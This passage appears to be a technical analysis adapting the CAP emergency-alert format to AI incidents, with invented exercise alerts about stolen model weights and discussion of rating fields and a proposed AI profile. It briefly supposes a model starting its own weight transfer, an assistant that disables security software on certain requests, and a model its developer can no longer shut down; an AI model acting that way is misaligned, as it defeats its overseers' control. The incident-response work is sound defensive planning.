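  <scope>Private</scope>
  <addresses>duty@agency-b.example duty@agency-c.example</addresses>
  <code>layer:Example-AI-Group:AI-Alert:v0.1</code>
  <code>TLP:AMBER+STRICT</code>
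  <note>Exercise 1. INVENTED INCIDENT.</note>
  <incidents>A-014</incidents>
  <info>
    <language>en-GB</language>
    <category>Security</category>
    <category>Infra</category>
    <event>Theft of AI model weights</event>
    <responseType>Execute</responseType>
    <urgency>Immediate</urgency>
    <severity>Severe</severity>
    <certainty>Likely</certainty>
    <eventCode>
      <valueName>OET:v1.0</valueName>
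      <value>OET-051</value>
    </eventCode>
    <eventCode>
      <valueName>AI-ALERT</valueName>
      <value>WEIGHT-THEFT</value>
    </eventCode>
    <expires>2027-03-09T22:30:00-00:00</expires>
    <senderName>AI Agency of Country A</senderName>
    <headline>Suspected theft of a frontier AI model: start step 1 of the joint plan</headline>
    <description>At 13:05 UTC a company found that a large amount of data had left the servers holding its most capable model. It puts the chance that the weights were copied at about 70%. It does not know whether a person or the model itself started the transfer.</description>
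    <instruction>Keep all network records from 8 March onwards. Phone the duty officer by 15:20 UTC. Do not contact the company or any hosting firm yet.</instruction>
    <contact>Duty officer, +00 000 0000. Quote A-014.</contact>
    <parameter><valueName>AI-Cause</valueName><value>unknown</value></parameter>
    <parameter><valueName>AI-HarmChance</valueName><value>30%</value></parameter>
    <parameter><valueName>AI-HarmStatus</valueName><value>none known</value></parameter>
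    <parameter><valueName>AI-Contained</valueName><value>unknown</value></parameter>
    <parameter><valueName>AI-ActBy</valueName><value>2027-03-09T15:20:00-00:00</value></parameter>
    <parameter><valueName>AI-Action</valueName><value>KEEP-RECORDS</value></parameter>
    <area>
      <areaDesc>Worldwide. Location of any copy unknown.</areaDesc>
    </area>
  </info>
</alert>
```

A real alert would have the status Actual and no exercise note. Everything beginning with "AI-" is an invented addition, which software can ignore if it doesn't recognise it. AI-HarmChance is the chance of serious harm if the theft is real, and in practice it would often be "unknown".

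The sharing label, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, is in a code field because CAP's restriction field is for messages with the scope Restricted. The label fits there because OASIS defines the code field as a place for special handling flags. The other code lets software recognize that the message follows the AI profile, and it copies the pattern OASIS recommends for its own event list.

OASIS requires a valid message to pass an automatic check against the schema and to follow written rules that the schema doesn't enforce. For example, a Private message must have at least one address, but the schema doesn't require it. An AI agency's software should check for an address itself, because an urgent alert addressed to nobody would otherwise pass the schema check.

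Nobody can predict when a stolen model will stop being dangerous, but OASIS's guide suggests setting the expiry time to the end of the agency's current period of responsibility, plus some extra time for a replacement to arrive. Here the duty officer's shift ends at 22:00 and the alert expires at 22:30, so the next officer has to send an update or let the alert lapse.

By 16:45 investigators have confirmed the theft. An Update replaces the earlier message, so it must repeat everything that still matters.

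```xml
<alert xmlns="urn:oasis:names:tc:emergency:cap:1.2">
  <identifier>A-20270309-02</identifier>
  <sender>duty@agency-a.example</sender>
  <sent>2027-03-09T16:45:00-00:00</sent>
  <status>Exercise</status>
  <msgType>Update</msgType>
  <scope>Private</scope>
  <addresses>duty@agency-b.example duty@agency-c.example</addresses>
  <code>layer:Example-AI-Group:AI-Alert:v0.1</code>
  <code>TLP:AMBER+STRICT</code>
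  <note>Exercise 1. INVENTED INCIDENT.</note>
  <references>duty@agency-a.example,A-20270309-01,2027-03-09T14:20:00-00:00</references>
  <incidents>A-014</incidents>
  <info>
    <language>en-GB</language>
    <category>Security</category>
    <category>Infra</category>
    <event>Theft of AI model weights</event>
    <responseType>Execute</responseType>
    <urgency>Immediate</urgency>
    <severity>Severe</severity>
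    <certainty>Observed</certainty>
    <eventCode>
      <valueName>OET:v1.0</valueName>
      <value>OET-051</value>
    </eventCode>
    <eventCode>
      <valueName>AI-ALERT</valueName>
      <value>WEIGHT-THEFT</value>
    </eventCode>
    <expires>2027-03-09T22:30:00-00:00</expires>
    <senderName>AI Agency of Country A</senderName>
    <headline>Theft of a frontier AI model confirmed: start step 2 of the joint plan</headline>
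    <description>Intruders used a stolen staff login to copy the complete weights to a server outside Country A. There is no sign that the model started the transfer.</description>
    <instruction>Keep all network records. Phone the duty officer for a list of suspect servers. Report by 18:45 UTC whether any are in your country.</instruction>
    <contact>Duty officer, +00 000 0000. Quote A-014.</contact>
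    <parameter><valueName>AI-Cause</valueName><value>no</value></parameter>
    <parameter><valueName>AI-HarmChance</valueName><value>30%</value></parameter>
    <parameter><valueName>AI-HarmStatus</valueName><value>none known</value></parameter>
    <parameter><valueName>AI-Contained</valueName><value>no</value></parameter>
    <parameter><valueName>AI-ActBy</valueName><value>2027-03-09T18:45:00-00:00</value></parameter>
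    <parameter><valueName>AI-Action</valueName><value>CALL</value></parameter>
    <area>
      <areaDesc>Worldwide. Exact location of the copy unknown.</areaDesc>
    </area>
  </info>
</alert>
```

The Update shows a problem with the proposed escalation criteria. The first criterion is whether AI was a causal factor, and here it was not, because people stole the model. An official who read the criterion literally would drop the case before reaching the third, under which stolen weights call for immediate escalation. The designers presumably want such a theft to count, so a profile should include an instruction not to discard an alert just because AI-Cause is "no".

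Suppose the company instead finds that the transfer was a routine backup. The agency then cancels the first alert.

```xml
<alert xmlns="urn:oasis:names:tc:emergency:cap:1.2">
  <identifier>A-20270309-03</identifier>
  <sender>duty@agency-a.example</sender>
  <sent>2027-03-09T17:10:00-00:00</sent>
  <status>Exercise</status>
  <msgType>Cancel</msgType>
  <scope>Private</scope>
  <addresses>duty@agency-b.example duty@agency-c.example</addresses>
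  <code>layer:Example-AI-Group:AI-Alert:v0.1</code>
  <code>TLP:AMBER+STRICT</code>
  <note>Exercise 1. INVENTED INCIDENT.</note>
  <references>duty@agency-a.example,A-20270309-01,2027-03-09T14:20:00-00:00</references>
  <incidents>A-014</incidents>
  <info>
    <language>en-GB</language>
    <category>Security</category>
    <category>Infra</category>
    <event>Theft of AI model weights</event>
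    <responseType>AllClear</responseType>
    <urgency>Past</urgency>
    <severity>Minor</severity>
    <certainty>Unlikely</certainty>
    <eventCode>
      <valueName>AI-ALERT</valueName>
      <value>WEIGHT-THEFT</value>
    </eventCode>
    <senderName>AI Agency of Country A</senderName>
    <headline>False alarm: no model weights were stolen</headline>
    <description>The transfer was a routine backup to the company's own second site.</description>
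    <instruction>Stop work on the joint plan. Tell everyone to whom you passed the alert.</instruction>
    <contact>Duty officer, +00 000 0000. Quote A-014.</contact>
  </info>
</alert>
```

This Cancel would be valid in CAP without its info block, but recipients would not learn why the agency had withdrawn the alert. The ratings are a little awkward because CAP has no certainty value for an event that did not happen, and the closest is Unlikely. The last instruction matters because the Cancel goes only to the two listed addresses, and CAP keeps no record of colleagues who received the alert from someone else.

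### Messages (b) and (c): the deciding fields

| Field | (b) Hospital attack | (c) Unsafe assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Public | Public, with details in a separate Private message |
| Category | Health, Infra, Security | Safety, Security |
| Event | Hospital computer failure | Unsafe behaviour by AI software |
| Response type | Avoid, Monitor | Avoid |
| Urgency | Immediate | Future |
| Severity | Severe | Severe |
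| Certainty | Observed | Observed |
| General event codes | OET-070 (electronic infrastructure issue), OET-051 (cybercrime threat) | OET-149 (product safety issue) |
| AI-Cause | medium | high |
| AI-HarmStatus | under way | none known |
| AI-HarmChance | Not needed | unknown |
| Area | The affected regions of each country | Worldwide |

Message (b) has several categories because OASIS recommends that recipients accept an alert if at least one category or event code is relevant to them. A health ministry and a cybersecurity agency could both accept the message without changing their filters.

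The three countries would send separate alerts in their own languages, with their own advice. The incidents field can hold several agencies' case numbers, so each country could list all three. Software could then group the alerts even if one country called the event a cyberattack and another a hospital emergency.

### One certainty rating for three questions

The Certainty field fits worst because the sender has to answer three questions: whether the event happened, whether AI caused it and whether harm will follow. For the suspected theft, the sender initially estimates about a 70% chance that it happened, doesn't know whether AI caused it, and estimates about a 30% chance of harm if the theft is real.

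If the sender used certainty for the chance that a theft has happened and will lead to serious harm, the figure would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, which CAP calls Possible. When investigators confirmed the theft, the most important news of the afternoon, the figure would rise to 30%, but the rating would still be Possible.

The certainty field works better if it covers only the event named in the event field, and parameters cover AI's role and the chance of harm. The rating in message (a) then rises from Likely to Observed when investigators confirm the theft. Weather alerts work in much the same way. In OASIS's sample thunderstorm warning, the storm is rated Observed, even though the damaging winds are only likely.

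This remedy works least well for message (c). Together, "Severe" and "Observed" could easily suggest that the assistant is already hurting people, and an ordinary alert app would ignore the parameter that corrects this. Most readers know from experience that a severe storm may leave their house untouched, but they have no similar experience with unsafe AI assistants. The headline should therefore state that there are no known cases of harm.

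### Severity and deadlines

Severe is the right rating for message (a), but CAP's focus on life and property gives the wrong reason for it. Weights are valuable property, so their theft would be Severe for the company even if the model were harmless. The sender should base the rating on the danger to other people instead.

Privacy harms are harder to rate. If the office assistant in message (c) had also sent 150,000 people's private health conversations to strangers, the incident would probably still be Minor on CAP's severity scale. A profile could add parameters for the type of harm and for its level on a five-point scale.

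The sender would still need a way to choose the level. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which use measurable thresholds such as more than 100,000 affected clients, two or more affected EU countries, or a disruption longer than 24 hours. The invented leak would exceed the first threshold, so an official could rate it without estimating people's distress. But this remedy works only for recipients who use the profile. Other software would still treat the alert as Minor, and a sender who changed it to Severe would make the rating less reliable for everyone.

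CAP's lack of deadlines is easier to fix. Its urgency scale is coarse, and none of its time fields is a deadline for action. The onset field gives the start of the event, and OASIS advises leaving it out when the event is only a threat of something worse. A parameter such as AI-ActBy can give an exact deadline. In message (c), it could set a three-day deadline for companies to restrict the assistant, alongside an urgency of Future.

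The sender should not copy this deadline from a reporting law. The EU code allows five days to report stolen weights, but the governments in message (a) need to start saving network records within an hour.

### Actions, event codes and places

CAP's Execute code suits message (a) because the governments have a joint plan. Without one, they would learn very little from the code. The Avoid code is a poor substitute for "remove the assistant's permission to manage security software". A short list of response codes for AI incidents, such as stop using, limit access, isolate, install an update, keep records and call the sender, would be more useful.

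Hospital software should not act on an "isolate" code automatically, because a single forged message could then shut the hospital down. A person should make that decision, at least until the network has a good record of checking its senders.

None of the three messages needs the event code for "other". OASIS lets senders choose a broader term when no exact one exists, so stolen weights can go under "cybercrime threat" and the unsafe assistant under "product safety issue". But the cybercrime code would group a stolen frontier model with a wave of fraudulent emails, so message (a) also has a code from an AI list. Recipients without the AI list can still send the alert to their cybersecurity staff, and those with it can see that the alert concerns stolen weights.

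The event field should remain free text. OASIS warns that people usually discover new types of event as they happen, and that a fixed list can delay an alert while partners agree on a change. It also recommends that recipients keep event codes in a separate table, which they can update without changing their software. Both suggestions would suit AI, because the first list of incident types will almost certainly be incomplete.

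Location is useful in message (b) because patients need to know which hospitals have problems. It matters little in message (a), which goes to named recipients regardless of where the stolen files are. In message (c), a worldwide area would cover billions of people who have never used the assistant. The public CAP alert would be most useful as a backup for customers the developer could not reach directly.

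### Details too dangerous to include

The most useful detail in an alert is sometimes also the most dangerous to publish. In message (c), listing the requests that make the assistant switch off security software would help attackers as well as companies.

CAP cannot hide this detail from only some readers, because the scope applies to the whole message. The sender would need to send a public message with the action to take and a private one, over a secure channel, with the technical details. Both should carry the same case number so that officials can match them.

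Splitting the alert does not completely solve the problem, because attackers can also learn from the public instruction. If it says "Remove the assistant's permission to manage security software", they know roughly where to look. "Stop using the assistant" reveals less but disrupts far more work. The agency could also wait for the developer to fix the flaw, but some customers would remain exposed without knowing it. CAP allows any of these choices but doesn't make it easier to choose between them.

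### Would message (b) reach American phones?

If one of the three countries is the United States, small changes to the facts or to the event's name determine whether message (b) meets the thresholds for an Imminent Threat Alert.

| Version of message (b) | Urgency | Severity | Certainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers have failed and patients are in danger | Immediate | Severe | Observed | Passes |
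| The same event, named "AI-run cyberattack", with a 40% chance that AI ran it | Immediate | Severe | Possible | Fails |
| The attack has a 40% chance of reaching this state | Expected | Severe | Possible | Fails |
| Hospitals have only postponed routine appointments | Immediate | Moderate | Observed | Fails |
| Nobody knows yet how badly the failure affects patients | Immediate | Unknown | Observed | Fails |

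The first two rows describe the same emergency. If the event's name includes AI, the certainty rating depends on how certain AI's role is, and doubt about that role blocks a warning about hospitals that have definitely lost their computers. Patients need to know that the hospital cannot treat them normally, whatever caused the failure. Public alerts should therefore name the effect and put the suspected cause in the description or a parameter.

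The third row is a loss, since people might want to collect medicines before the attack reaches them. The last row is more worrying, because in the first hour the hospitals may not know how many patients are in danger, and correctly entering Unknown keeps the alert off phones.

A text for the version that passes could read:

> Example State Health Dept: A computer failure is delaying care at hospitals across Example State. In a life-threatening emergency, call 911 now. For anything else, phone your doctor before going to a hospital. Bring a list of your medicines. Next update at 6:00 PM.

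This is about 265 characters long, well within the 360-character limit. It does not mention AI, but readers could not act on that information anyway.

Good ratings alone would not get the alert through, because alerting administrators decide which event codes qualify for each class of phone alert, according to FEMA. An AI or health agency should therefore settle on a code with them before an emergency. The details may also change, since the FCC is asking how to make phone alerts more effective (McLane, 2026, *From the Commission, WEA Questions and Other Matters*).

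Message (c) would fail only because of its urgency rating. That seems right for a product flaw with no known victims, but the message would pass if the sender changed its urgency from Future to Expected. Message (a)'s ratings would already pass, so if someone sent it to the American system by mistake, only its Private scope would keep it off phones.

### What an AI profile would contain

An AI profile could be fairly short. The following parameters would cover most of the gaps in the three messages.

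| Parameter | What it gives | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Cause | Confidence that AI caused the event | no, low, medium, high, unknown |
| AI-HarmChance | Chance of serious harm if the event is real | A percentage, a range or unknown |
| AI-HarmStatus | Whether harm has begun | none known, under way, stopped, unknown |
| AI-HarmType | Kind of harm | life, property, infrastructure, privacy, other rights, mental health |
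| AI-HarmLevel | Size of the harm | 1 to 5, or unknown |
| AI-Contained | Whether the problem is under control | no, partly, yes, unknown |
| AI-ActBy | Deadline for action | Date and time |
| AI-Action | What to do | STOP-USE, LIMIT-ACCESS, ISOLATE, UPDATE, KEEP-RECORDS, CALL |
| AI-Model | Developer, model and version | Text, or withheld |

The profile would also need a tag to identify its version, a place for the sharing label and a few event codes:

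- WEIGHT-THEFT, for stolen model weights;
- CONTROL-LOSS, for a model its developer can no longer correct or shut down;
- WEAPONS-HELP, for expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- AI-ATTACK, for a cyberattack in which AI plays a major part;
- UNSAFE-MODEL, for dangerous behaviour in a model already in use;
- OTHER-AI, for anything else.

The first three match the immediate triggers in the proposed escalation criteria, so an agency could send one of them as soon as it had good reason to suspect the event, without waiting for an estimate of harm.

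The profile should probably require only AI-Cause, AI-HarmStatus and AI-Action, and CAP's own description, instruction, contact and expiry fields, because every extra required field gives a tired duty officer another reason to delay. The other parameters can wait for an Update. Before settling on this list, the agencies should give several officers the same facts from the first hour of an incident and measure how long they take to write an alert and how often their ratings agree.
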